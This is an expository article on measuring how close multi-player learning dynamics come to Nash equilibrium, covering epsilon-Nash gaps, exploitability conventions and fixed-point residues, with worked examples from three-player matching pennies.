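# Measuring how close multi-player learning comes to Nash equilibrium: epsilon-Nash gaps and fixed-point residues

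## What does it mean for several learners to converge?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the theory of learning in games, players repeat the same game many times and adjust their strategies after each round, rather than working out an equilibrium beforehand. They may or may not end up at one.

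Programs that learn by playing against themselves have reached superhuman strength in Go, poker and Stratego. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) say that self-play methods for computing Nash equilibria made this possible. Companies also use learning software to bid for advertisements and set prices. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out that it matters economically whether such software settles at an equilibrium or makes prices cycle.

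Researchers use two measures to judge whether a learning process has converged. The epsilon-Nash gap is the most that any player could still gain by changing only their own strategy. The fixed-point residue is how far one application of an update rule would move the current strategies.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

A finite game has n players, and each player i has a finite list of actions. A payoff function uᵢ gives player i a number for every combination of actions the players might choose. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1. Any finite game can be rescaled this way, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive constant, does not change which strategies that player prefers. On this scale, a gain of 0.05 is a twentieth of the widest possible range of payoffs.

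A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as heads with probability 0.7 and tails with 0.3. A strategy profile x contains one mixed strategy for each player, where xᵢ is player i's strategy and x₋ᵢ is everyone else's. The players draw their actions independently, so the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities. The expected payoff uᵢ(x) is player i's average payoff over all combinations, weighted by those probabilities.

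It helps to break the expected payoff down by action. Let vᵢ(a) be what player i would earn on average by playing action a for certain while the others keep their strategies. The list of these numbers is player i's payoff vector, and

uᵢ(x) = the sum over all actions a of xᵢ(a) · vᵢ(a).

A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of the entries in the payoff vector, so it cannot earn more than the largest entry. A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against x₋ᵢ, and some single action is therefore always a best response. The deviation gain of player i at x is the largest entry of the payoff vector minus uᵢ(x).

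A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile at which every player's deviation gain is zero. If the gains are not all zero but none exceeds ε, the profile is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) states this condition as a bound on the maximum gain over all players and the strategies each could switch to. Some authors add up the players' gains instead. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, but game theory does not specify how players get to one, as Mukherji and Runkle (2000) remark in *Learning to Be Unpredictable*.

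### A running example: three-player matching pennies

Three players simultaneously show heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2, player 2 earns 1 for matching player 3, and player 3 earns 1 for *not* matching player 1. A player who fails earns 0. The economist James Jordan studied the game in 1993, and many papers call it Jordan's game. *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018) uses payoffs of +1 and −1, which is the same game on a different scale.

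Turning over all three coins at once changes nobody's payoff, so four cases cover all eight outcomes:

| Outcome | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 | Who would gain by switching |
|---|---|---|
| All three show the same side | 1, 1, 0 | Player 3 |
| Only player 3 differs | 1, 0, 1 | Player 2 |
| Only player 1 differs | 0, 1, 1 | Player 1 |
| Only player 2 differs | 0, 0, 0 | Any of the three |

At least one player always fails, and any player who fails could have succeeded by showing the other side. So the game has no equilibrium in which all three players pick a side with certainty.

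We can find the mixed equilibria using p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 play heads. Each player's payoff vector depends on only one other player. With the payoff for heads listed first, the vectors are (p₂, 1 − p₂) for player 1, (p₃, 1 − p₃) for player 2 and (1 − p₁, p₁) for player 3.

Suppose that p₂ > ½ at an equilibrium. Then player 1 does strictly better with heads, so p₁ = 1. Player 3 wants to differ from player 1 and must play tails, so p₃ = 0. But then player 2 does strictly better with tails, so p₂ = 0, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming p₂ < ½ leads to a contradiction in the same way, so p₂ = ½. Player 2 is willing to mix only if heads and tails have the same expected payoff, which requires p₃ = ½, and player 3 is willing to mix only if p₁ = ½. At that profile every action gives every player an expected payoff of ½, so nobody can gain by switching.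 Because this is the only equilibrium, the game is a good test, since it is easy to see how far a learner is from it.

The game is also hard to learn. Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe (1994), in *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games*, describe its equilibrium as locally unstable under a simple model of learning from past play.

### Learning dynamics and two update rules

Learning dynamics arise when every player updates its strategy by a fixed rule after each round. As Bichler and colleagues stress, what each learner observes depends on how the others learn, so the best strategy this round may be a poor one ten rounds later.

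Projected gradient ascent, which Bürgermeister, Durmann and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, treat as the simplest form of gradient learning, raises the probability of actions that pay well in proportion to their payoff:

new xᵢ = Π[xᵢ + η vᵢ].

The step size η is a small positive number. The step uses the payoff vector vᵢ because it is the gradient of the expected payoff uᵢ, so it gives the rate at which uᵢ rises as each probability rises. Adding η vᵢ usually produces numbers that no longer sum to 1, so the projection Π replaces them with the nearest probability distribution in straight-line distance. In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) write the same step as choosing the strategy that maximises the player's expected payoff minus a penalty, the squared distance from the old strategy divided by 2η. Without the penalty,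 the new strategy would be a best response.

Multiplicative weights multiplies instead of adding:

new xᵢ(a) = xᵢ(a) · exp(η vᵢ(a)) ÷ S,

where S is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. If a player starts from equal probabilities, the weight of an action after many rounds is the exponential of η times everything that action would have earned so far. Cai and colleagues work with an "optimistic" version, which counts the latest round's payoffs twice.

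In one step of matching pennies, player 1 starts at 50/50, player 2 plays heads with probability 0.6, and η is 0.1, so player 1's payoff vector is (0.6, 0.4). Gradient ascent first produces (0.56, 0.54), and the projection subtracts 0.05 from each entry to give (0.51, 0.49). Multiplicative weights gives about (0.505, 0.495). The two methods differ more near probability zero. Gradient ascent can reduce an action's probability to zero and later raise it again, but multiplicative weights can do neither because it multiplies each probability by a positive number.

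Both rules, as written, require each player to see its whole payoff vector, including what the actions it did not play would have earned. This is called full or gradient feedback. Under bandit feedback, a player sees only the payoff of the action it took, so it must estimate the rest and learns more slowly. For two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Cai and colleagues prove that after T rounds the gap of their method shrinks in proportion to 1/T with full feedback, but only at a rate of about T^(−1/5) with bandit feedback. A player does not need to know the others' payoff functions in either case.

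With a fixed step size, each rule defines a map F that takes the current profile x to the next one, F(x), and learning applies F repeatedly. A fixed point of F is a profile x with F(x) = x, so play that reaches it stays there.

For projected gradient ascent, the fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) gives a short proof for its own game, and the argument applies to every finite game. A point p is the projection of z exactly when (z − p) · (y − p) ≤ 0 for every allowed y. A strategy profile x is a fixed point when it is the projection of x + ηv, where η is the step size and v joins the payoff vectors of all players. Substituting z = x + ηv and p = x reduces the condition to v · (y − x) ≤ 0 for every profile y. When y differs from x in only one player's strategy, this means that player cannot gain by changing strategy alone.

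Multiplicative weights also has fixed points that are not Nash equilibria. If all three players in matching pennies play heads with certainty, the update rule keeps each player's probability of tails at zero. But player 3 earns 0 and would earn 1 by switching to tails, the largest possible gain from deviating. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) notes that in two-player games whose only equilibrium mixes all actions, every pure-strategy profile is a fixed point of the optimistic version but none is an equilibrium.

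### Three meanings of "converged"

Papers on learning in games use the word "converged" for three different facts.

Convergence of several learners can mean three things. The first is that their strategies have stopped moving. Gemp and colleagues observe that analyses of gradient descent typically track the distance between one round's strategies and the next. The second is that no player can gain much by deviating. Cai and colleagues use this meaning when they define a convergence rate f(T), which requires that for every T, the profile played in round T is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = f(T). The third is that the strategies are close to an exact equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) starts from a definition of this kind, under which play from every starting profile must approach a limit that is a Nash equilibrium.

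For projected gradient ascent, if any of the three measures is exactly zero, the other two are as well. But learning processes mostly produce small values rather than zeros, and then the measures can disagree. For example, consider a player with two actions whose payoffs are 0.50 and 0.51 whatever the others do. At equilibrium, this player always takes the better action. If it starts by always taking the worse one and learns by gradient ascent with η = 0.1, its probabilities change by only 0.0005 each round, and its deviation gain never exceeds 0.01. Yet it starts as far from equilibrium as possible and needs 2,000 rounds to get there. Someone who checked only movement, or only the deviation gain, would have called it converged in the first round.

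Many classical guarantees for learning rules concern a different quantity, regret, which is the average extra payoff per round that a player would have earned by playing the best single action in every past round. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) restates the known result that when all players use gradient ascent with suitable step sizes, their total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so their average regret falls to zero.

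A player can have low regret over all past rounds together and still have had a large gain available from deviating in every round. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails while player 1 mixes 50/50. After any even number of rounds, player 1 has earned ½ per round on average, and neither "always heads" nor "always tails" would have earned more, so player 1's regret is zero. But in each round player 1 could have earned 1 by showing the right side, a deviation gain of ½.

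When every player's average regret goes to zero, the empirical distribution of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over joint actions in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action chosen in advance. The set can be very large. Bichler and colleagues cite a result that it can include distributions in which every player always uses a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do.

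### Why a measure is needed

In three-player matching pennies, we can check a learner's progress by seeing how far the three probabilities are from one half. We can't do this in most games because their equilibria aren't known in advance. Computing an equilibrium is intractable in general, even with two players, and Biggar and colleagues report that no known rule with efficiently computable steps reaches one in every game from every starting point. A learning process may therefore well fail to converge. The epsilon-Nash gap and the fixed-point residue can be computed from the current profile and the payoffs alone, without knowing an equilibrium.

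## How is the epsilon-Nash gap defined and computed?

The gap builds on the deviation gains, one for each player. In terms of the payoff vector vᵢ, the deviation gain of player i at the profile x is

gᵢ(x) = maxₐ vᵢ(a) − uᵢ(x).

The epsilon-Nash gap is the largest of these numbers, and the total gap is their sum:

gap(x) = maxᵢ gᵢ(x)

total(x) = g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + gₙ(x).

A profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when its gap is at most ε. For example, suppose the players in three-player matching pennies play heads with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5.

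| Player | Payoff for heads | Payoff for tails | Payoff now | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 · 0.7 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The gap is 0.16 and the total gap is 0.26. Player 2's strategy is the furthest from one half, but player 2 has nothing to gain by changing it because player 3 is tossing a fair coin. Player 1 could exploit player 2's bias by always playing heads, so the bias adds to player 1's gain.

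No deviation gain is negative, because no strategy earns more than the best single action. The largest of n non-negative numbers is at most their sum, and the sum is at most n times the largest, so

gap(x) ≤ total(x) ≤ n · gap(x).

In the example, these bounds are 0.16 ≤ 0.26 ≤ 0.48. The total gap equals the lower bound when only one player can gain, and the upper bound when all players can gain equally. Both measures are zero if and only if the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Cai and colleagues state their convergence rates using the total gap, since a total gap of ε guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium. But with 100 players, a 0.01-Nash equilibrium can have a total gap of 1, so a strict limit on the total gap can exclude profiles that meet the same limit on the ε-Nash gap.

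The total gap, which is the sum of the players' gains, is easier to minimise directly than the largest gain. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) ran the same descent method twice on a small three-player poker game, once to reduce the sum and once to reduce the largest gain. After 20,000 steps, the largest gain was 0.0016 in the first run and 0.0236 in the second. Ganzfried's explanation is that taking the maximum over players makes the function less smooth, so its slope is a poorer guide to the next step. The comparison covers only one game.

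### What the computation costs

Although a player can switch to infinitely many mixed strategies, it is enough to check single actions, because one of them is always a best response. Computing the gap therefore requires only n payoff vectors, one per player.

Each entry vᵢ(a) is player i's average payoff from action a over the other players' possible actions, weighted by the product of their probabilities. If n players have m actions each, the game has mⁿ outcomes. The arithmetic takes only a few operations per entry in the payoff table, so the main obstacle is the size of the table. Two players with 100 actions each have 10,000 outcomes, and a laptop computes both payoff vectors almost instantly. Thirty players with two actions each have more than a billion outcomes, and fifty have about 10¹⁵.

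Some games have a much shorter description. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games against the others. With fifty players and two actions each, such a game needs at most 50 × 49 tables of four numbers, or 9,800 numbers in all. Three-player matching pennies is a polymatrix game, which is why each payoff vector above depends on only one other player. Other games lack this structure, but a short program can still calculate their payoffs. According to *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014), it is unclear how to find even an approximate best response to mixed strategies in these games without randomness. With randomness, one can sample the other players' actions many times and average the payoff from each of the player's own actions.

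In card games, a pure strategy is a plan for every situation a player may face, so even one player's list of pure strategies is very long. In Ganzfried's poker game with a five-card deck, each player faces 20 situations with two choices in each, which gives 2²⁰ plans, or more than a million. But each player has only 40 action sequences, and a linear program over those sequences finds a best response without listing the plans. Larger games can make an exact best response impractical because computing it requires a full pass through the game tree. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) puts two-player no-limit poker at about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which is too many for a full pass, so researchers train an approximate best response instead.

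### Relatives of the gap

Duality gap is another name for the total gap of a two-player zero-sum game, as Cai and colleagues note. The two players' current payoffs cancel in the sum, which leaves

total(x) = maxₐ u₁(a, x₂) − min_b u₁(x₁, b).

The first term is the most that player 1 can earn against player 2's strategy. The second is what player 1's strategy earns against the opponent strategy that is worst for it. Each term depends on only one player's probabilities, and the gap is a convex function of the strategy profile, so descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. *ApproxED* (2023) proves that the gap is also convex for polymatrix games whose payoffs always add up to a constant. In general games the current payoffs do not cancel, and Ganzfried notes that the gap is then not convex.

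Poker researchers usually report "exploitability", a word with several meanings. In two-player matching pennies, player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ. Suppose player 1 plays heads with probability 0.3 and player 2 plays heads with probability 0.7. Player 1 earns 0.42 and could earn 0.70, while player 2 earns 0.58 and could also earn 0.70, so their deviation gains are 0.28 and 0.12.

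*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games and learning algorithms, calls the sum of the gains NashConv, which is 0.40 here. It defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, which gives 0.20. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, and *RSD-Poker* (2026) also use half the sum. In ApproxED, the exploitability of a two-player game of this kind is the duality gap itself, 0.40. Ganzfried uses "exploitability" for the largest gain, 0.28.

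*Approximate exploitability* instead measures how far the worst-case payoff of each player's strategy falls short of the value of the game, which is what the player earns when both sides play optimally. In the example, the value is ½ for each player and both strategies earn 0.3 in the worst case, so each shortfall is 0.20. The shortfalls add up to 0.40, as the deviation gains do, but their maximum is different. The paper calls a profile an ε-Nash equilibrium when no shortfall exceeds ε, so this profile is a 0.20-Nash equilibrium even though player 1 could gain 0.28 by switching. A player's deviation gain cannot exceed the sum of the two shortfalls, so it is at most twice the largest shortfall.

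In continuous games a strategy is a number or a vector, such as a price or a transmission power, and the best deviation no longer comes from a finite list. The Nikaido–Isoda function compares the profile x with a second profile y:

Ψ(x, y) = the sum over all players i of uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x).

The Nikaido–Isoda function adds up what the players would gain if each separately switched from xᵢ to yᵢ. Its maximum over y is the total gap. Qin and Etesami (2023), in *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games*, study games in which each player also controls a changing state of its own, such as a household's stored electricity. Their learning method converges in polynomial time in an averaged version of this gap, which they describe as a weaker distance. They need an additional assumption about the game to prove convergence to a stable ε-Nash equilibrium.

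If strategies are unbounded, the total gap can be infinite. Suppose player 1 wants to minimize z₁ · z₂, player 2 wants to maximize it, and each player may choose any real number. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). At (0.001, 0.001), player 1 can reduce the product without limit by lowering z₁, so the gain from deviating is infinite even though the profile is very close to equilibrium. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis, 2020) therefore counts only deviations to a bounded set of strategies.

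Researchers who treat equilibria as solutions of variational inequalities often use a linearised gap. For a strategy profile x, this is the largest value of v · (y − x) over all allowed profiles y, where v combines the gradients of each player's payoff with respect to that player's own strategy, taken at x. The variational inequality requires v · (y − x) ≤ 0 for every allowed y, which is also the condition for x to be a fixed point of projected gradient ascent. In a finite game the linearised gap equals the total gap, because each payoff is linear in the player's own strategy. If payoffs are concave in the player's own strategy, the linearised gap is at least as large as the total gap. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses this inequality to bound a player's gain. For example, a player with payoff 1 − x² who can choose any x from −1 to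 1 and plays 0.1 can gain at most 0.01, by moving to 0. The slope at 0.1 is −0.2, so the linearised gap is −0.2 × (−1 − 0.1) = 0.22, reached at y = −1.

### Well-supported equilibria

A small gap allows a player to use a very bad action if it does so rarely. If a player takes an action that earns 0 with probability 0.01, and otherwise takes its best action, which earns 1, the deviation gain is only 0.01. *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3* (2013) calls this a practical drawback of ε-Nash equilibria and gives it as the reason for a stricter notion, the ε-well-supported equilibrium, in which every action that a player uses with positive probability earns within ε of that player's best action.

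Every ε-well-supported equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The deviation gain is the average amount by which the player's actions fall short of the best one, weighted by how often the player uses them. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, each action the player uses falls short by at most ε, so the average does too. The converse is false. At (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) in three-player matching pennies, player 1 plays tails 40% of the time, although tails earns 0.3 and heads earns 0.7. The profile is a 0.16-Nash equilibrium but is well-supported only for ε of 0.4 or more.

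In two-player games it is possible to repair a profile with a small enough gap. Let each player have n actions, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Chen, Deng and Teng, in *Computing Nash Equilibria*, show how to turn any ε²/(8n)-Nash equilibrium into an ε-well-supported one in polynomial time. Here n counts actions, not players. The proof has three steps:

1. Call an action bad if it earns at least ε/2 less than the player's best action. Moving a bad action's probability p to the best action would gain at least p · ε/2. No deviation gains more than ε²/(8n), so p is at most ε/(4n). With fewer than n bad actions, their probabilities add up to at most ε/4.
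2. Set the probabilities of all bad actions to zero, for both players, and spread what was removed over the remaining actions.
3. Each player has moved at most ε/4 of its probability. This changes the payoff of any of the opponent's actions by at most ε/4, and the difference between two actions by at most ε/2. An action that now trails the best by more than ε must have trailed by more than ε/2 before, so step 2 has already removed it.

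*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), a later paper by the same three researchers, removes the factor n by moving the probability of all bad actions at once instead of bounding them one by one. A gap of ε²/8 is then enough. With 100 actions and a target of ε = 0.1, the allowed gap rises from 0.0000125 to 0.00125. The condition is still demanding, and a gap of 0.16 would guarantee nothing, because the corresponding ε is about 1.13 and payoffs differ by at most 1.

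The repair produces a new profile and doesn't describe the one the learners are playing. Multiplicative weights, for instance, never reduces a probability to zero. If an action always earns 0.5 less than another, its probability shrinks toward zero, and so does its contribution to the gap, but the profile never becomes well-supported for any ε below 0.5. So the gap is the better measure of progress for such rules.

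Well-supported equilibria are useful mainly in proofs about how hard equilibria are to find, because the condition compares two actions at a time. Finding one is much harder than checking one. For two-player games, *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) lowers the guaranteed ε from ⅔, achieved by the first such algorithm, to ½, which is still half the payoff range. For games with many players and two actions each, *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) proves that the number of payoffs an algorithm must look up to find a well-supported equilibrium for a constant ε grows exponentially with the number of players.

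### Units

Adding a constant to a player's payoffs leaves every deviation gain unchanged, but multiplying them by c multiplies the gain by c. Changing the payoffs from 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 doubles the gap at (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) from 0.16 to 0.32 and the total gap from 0.26 to 0.52, although the players' strategies are the same. An ε therefore means little without the payoff range. Dividing the gap by the range gives 0.16 on both scales.

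Scaling only one player's payoffs can also change the gap, even though the equilibrium and everyone's incentives stay the same. If player 3's payoffs are ten times as large, player 3's gain becomes 1.0 and determines the gap. Taking a maximum or a sum over players makes sense only if a unit of payoff is comparable between them.

A relative version of the measure requires each player to earn at least (1 − ε) times its best possible payoff. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* points out that this version is unaffected by scaling the payoffs but may be affected by shifting them. In the running example, player 1 earns 0.54 out of a possible 0.70, a relative loss of about 23%. If we add 10 to all of player 1's payoffs, the loss falls to about 1.5%.

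Poker results may also be reported in milliblinds per hand. A milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, a forced bet. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduces earlier experiments, converts all its results to exploitability because some of the original papers reported exploitability and others NashConv, sometimes in milliblinds. For example, a NashConv of 0.08 big blinds per hand is the same result as an exploitability of 40 milliblinds per hand. RSD-Poker distinguishes both measures from what it calls solver regret, which scores a decision in a single state and involves no best response to a whole strategy.

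### Averages and maxima with many players

The average gain is the total gap divided by n. In a market with 1,000 traders, a profile where one trader could gain 0.5 and the others nothing has a gap of 0.5 and an average gain of 0.0005. A profile where every trader could gain 0.01 has a gap and an average gain of 0.01. The second profile is 50 times better by the gap but 20 times worse by the average.

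*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) presents a method for large games that follows the gradient of the average gain. A low average still allows a few players to have large gains, but it limits how many. If the average gain is 0.01, at most a tenth of the players can gain more than 0.1, since more would push the average above 0.01. *Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players* (2017) calls a profile an (ε, δ)-weak approximate Nash equilibrium if at least a fraction 1 − δ of the players cannot gain more than ε. An average gain of 0.01 therefore guarantees a (0.1, 0.1)-weak equilibrium.

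*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) gives a repair similar to the one for two-player games. It applies to polymatrix games in which the players form two groups and each player plays against everyone in the other group. The repair turns an (ε, δ)-weak equilibrium into one in which the same fraction of players use only actions whose payoffs are within √ε · (√ε + 5) of their best. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.05.

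A claim that no player has a reason to change strategy requires the gap, while the average is enough to claim that a typical player has little reason to. The ratio of the gap to the average shows how concentrated the possible gains are. It is 1 when all players can gain equally and n when only one player can gain. At (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), the average is about 0.087 and the ratio is about 1.8.

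## What is a fixed-point residue?

To find the epsilon-Nash gap, we look for a better strategy for each player. To find a fixed-point residue, we apply an update map to the strategies once and measure how far they move. If a map F takes each strategy profile x to a new point F(x), the residue of F at x is

residue(x) = ‖F(x) − x‖.

Here ‖·‖ is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every player's probabilities. The residue is zero exactly at the fixed points of F. Many papers use the term "residual", and some use the largest change in any one probability instead of the straight-line distance.

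The residue depends on the map as well as on the profile. A map that leaves every profile unchanged has a residue of zero everywhere, even where players could gain a lot by switching strategies. So a small residue is evidence of equilibrium only if the map's fixed points are equilibria, and anyone who reports a residue has to name the map.

Even with a suitable map, a small residue means only that the map barely moves the profile. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) uses the term "weak fixed point" for such a point and "strong" for a point near an actual fixed point. In some problems a weak fixed point is of little use. The value of a simple stochastic game is a fixed point of a known function, and a weak fixed point of that function is easy to compute but does not give even a rough estimate of the value. For the map that Nash used,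 however, the paper shows that weak fixed points correspond to ε-Nash equilibria.

### Nash's map

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved his existence theorem by constructing a map whose fixed points are the equilibria. For each action a of player i, let φᵢ(a) be the amount by which a would beat the player's current payoff, or zero if it would not:

φᵢ(a) = max(0, vᵢ(a) − uᵢ(x)).

The map adds these amounts to the probabilities and rescales:

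new xᵢ(a) = (xᵢ(a) + φᵢ(a)) ÷ (1 + the sum of φᵢ(b) over all actions b).

If x is an equilibrium, every φ is zero and the map leaves x unchanged. Conversely, suppose the map leaves x unchanged. Among the actions a player uses, the least profitable one earns no more than the player's average, so its φ is zero. The numerator for that action is then its old probability, and since the new probability is the same, the denominator must be 1. Every φ for that player is therefore zero, and no action would improve the player's payoff. The map is continuous, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map of this kind has a fixed point.

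At the earlier profile (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) in three-player matching pennies, Player 1 would gain 0.16 by switching to heads, so their probability of heads rises from 0.6 to 0.76 ÷ 1.16, or about 0.655, a change of about 0.055. Player 2 has nothing to gain, so their probabilities don't change. Player 3 would gain 0.10 by switching to tails, so their probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ 1.1, a change of about 0.045. Counting the matching changes in the probabilities of tails, the residue is about 0.101.

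Like the gap, this residue depends on the payoff scale. With payoffs of +1 and −1, player 1 moves by 0.097 instead of 0.055, which is less than double because the denominator grows too.

### The natural residual

The natural map is one step of projected gradient ascent with a step size of 1, and the natural residual is its residue:

natural residual(x) = ‖Π[x + v] − x‖,

where v and Π are the joint payoff vector and the projection from gradient ascent. Its fixed points are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

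At (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), adding the payoff vector (0.7, 0.3) to player 1's strategy (0.6, 0.4) gives (1.3, 0.7), and the projection subtracts 0.5 from each entry, leaving (0.8, 0.2). Player 2's strategy does not change, and player 3's goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6). The natural residual is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.316.

Projection takes little computation for probability distributions but much more for complicated strategy sets, such as the possible routes through a road network. McKenzie, Heaton and colleagues (2024), in *Three-Operator Splitting for Learning to Predict Equilibria in Convex Games*, therefore use a different map, which projects separately onto two simpler sets whose overlap is the strategy set. The fixed points of this map are not equilibria, but one more projection recovers the equilibrium from a fixed point.

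For example, suppose a single player has two actions that earn 1 and 0, so the best strategy is (1, 0). Let the two simpler sets be the pairs of numbers that sum to 1 and the pairs with no negative entry. With a step size of 1, the fixed point of the splitting map is (2, 1), which is not a probability distribution. Projecting it onto the pairs that sum to 1 gives (1, 0). The algorithm stops when successive points are close together, so its stopping rule uses a residue of the splitting map, measured at points that may not be strategies.

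### The tangent residual

The natural residual shrinks when a player is close to the edge of the strategy set, because the projection cuts the step short. The tangent residual depends on which directions are open to the players, but not on how close the edge is. At a given profile, the tangent cone contains every direction in which the players can move some distance without leaving their strategy sets. Projecting v onto this cone removes the part of v that the boundary blocks, and the tangent residual is the length of what remains.

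If a player uses every action, the projection subtracts the average of the payoff vector from each of its entries. At (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) this gives (0.2, −0.2) for player 1, (0, 0) for player 2 and (−0.1, 0.1) for player 3. The tangent residual is again about 0.316, because a natural step from this profile does not reach the boundary.

The natural and tangent residuals differ when the boundary of the strategy set cuts the step short. Suppose a player plays heads with probability 0.9 and has the payoff vector (0.7, 0.3). The natural step stops at probability 1, so this player contributes 0.1 · √2 ≈ 0.141 to the natural residual. The player contributes 0.2 · √2 ≈ 0.283 to the tangent residual, and this contribution stays the same however close the probability of heads comes to 1. At exactly 1, the player cannot move any further toward heads, so the tangent contribution drops to zero.

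Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) prove in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* that the tangent residual is never smaller than the natural residual. Let z = x + v be the end of the unprojected step, p the projection of z onto the strategy sets, and q the projection of z onto the cone with its tip at x.

1. Because q is the projection onto a cone that starts at x, the lines from q to x and to z meet at a right angle, so ‖v‖² = ‖x − q‖² + ‖z − q‖².
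2. Because p is the projection onto a convex set that contains x, the corresponding angle at p is at least a right angle, so ‖v‖² ≥ ‖x − p‖² + ‖z − p‖².
3. The cone contains the strategy sets, so z is at least as far from p as from q.

So the natural residual, ‖x − p‖, is at most the tangent residual, ‖x − q‖. Cai and his co-authors use the tangent residual because it never increases under the extragradient method in the class of games they study, whereas the natural residual can.

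Away from the boundary, the tangent residual can also be interpreted in terms of payoff gains. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* shows that if one player takes a gradient step of size η while the others keep their strategies fixed, that player gains η times the squared length of their part of the projected gradient. For player 1 the squared length is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so a step of size 1, which moves the probability of heads from 0.6 to 0.8, raises the payoff by 0.08, from 0.54 to 0.62.

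The same paper builds a loss function from a simpler version, which subtracts the average everywhere, including at the boundary. That version is zero at equilibria where the players use all their actions, but it misses pure equilibria, where the gradient still points outwards. In an artificial seven-player game with five symmetric equilibria, the simpler loss finds four and misses the fifth, which is pure. Adding a small bonus for randomising recovers it and leads to the next map.

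### The smoothed best response

A best response puts all its probability on the best actions, so a tiny change in payoffs can make it jump from one action to another. The logit map smooths the jump:

new xᵢ(a) = exp(vᵢ(a) ÷ τ) ÷ S,

where S again makes the probabilities sum to 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly the player favours better actions. At a low temperature the player almost always takes the best action, and at a high one all actions become nearly equally likely. A fixed point of the logit map is a quantal response equilibrium.

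With a temperature of 0.5, the logit map moves player 1's probability of heads from 0.6 to 0.69, player 2's from 0.7 to 0.5 and player 3's from 0.5 to 0.40. Player 2's probability changes the most, although player 2's deviation gain is zero. Player 2's two actions have the same expected payoff, so any mixture is a best response, but the logit map always returns the even mixture.

### The learning rule's own update

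The simplest residue to record is the change in strategies from one round of learning to the next. For projected gradient ascent, this is the natural residual with step size η instead of 1. When the players' probabilities of heads are (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), one round of multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 changes them by about 0.010, 0 and 0.005.

| Map, applied at (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Residue |
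|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's map | +0.055 | 0 | −0.045 | 0.101 |
| Natural map, step 1 | +0.200 | 0 | −0.100 | 0.316 |
| Tangent-cone version | +0.200 | 0 | −0.100 | 0.316 |
| Logit map, temperature 0.5 | +0.090 | −0.200 | −0.099 | 0.340 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.1 | +0.010 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.015 |

The middle columns give the changes in the probability of heads. The gap is 0.16 in every row, while the residue varies by a factor of more than 20.

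### Fixed points that are not equilibria

Multiplicative weights multiplies each probability by exp(η vᵢ(a)) ÷ S. An action with positive probability keeps that probability only if this factor is 1, so at a fixed point all the actions a player uses must have the same payoff. Unused actions can have any payoff, even a higher one.

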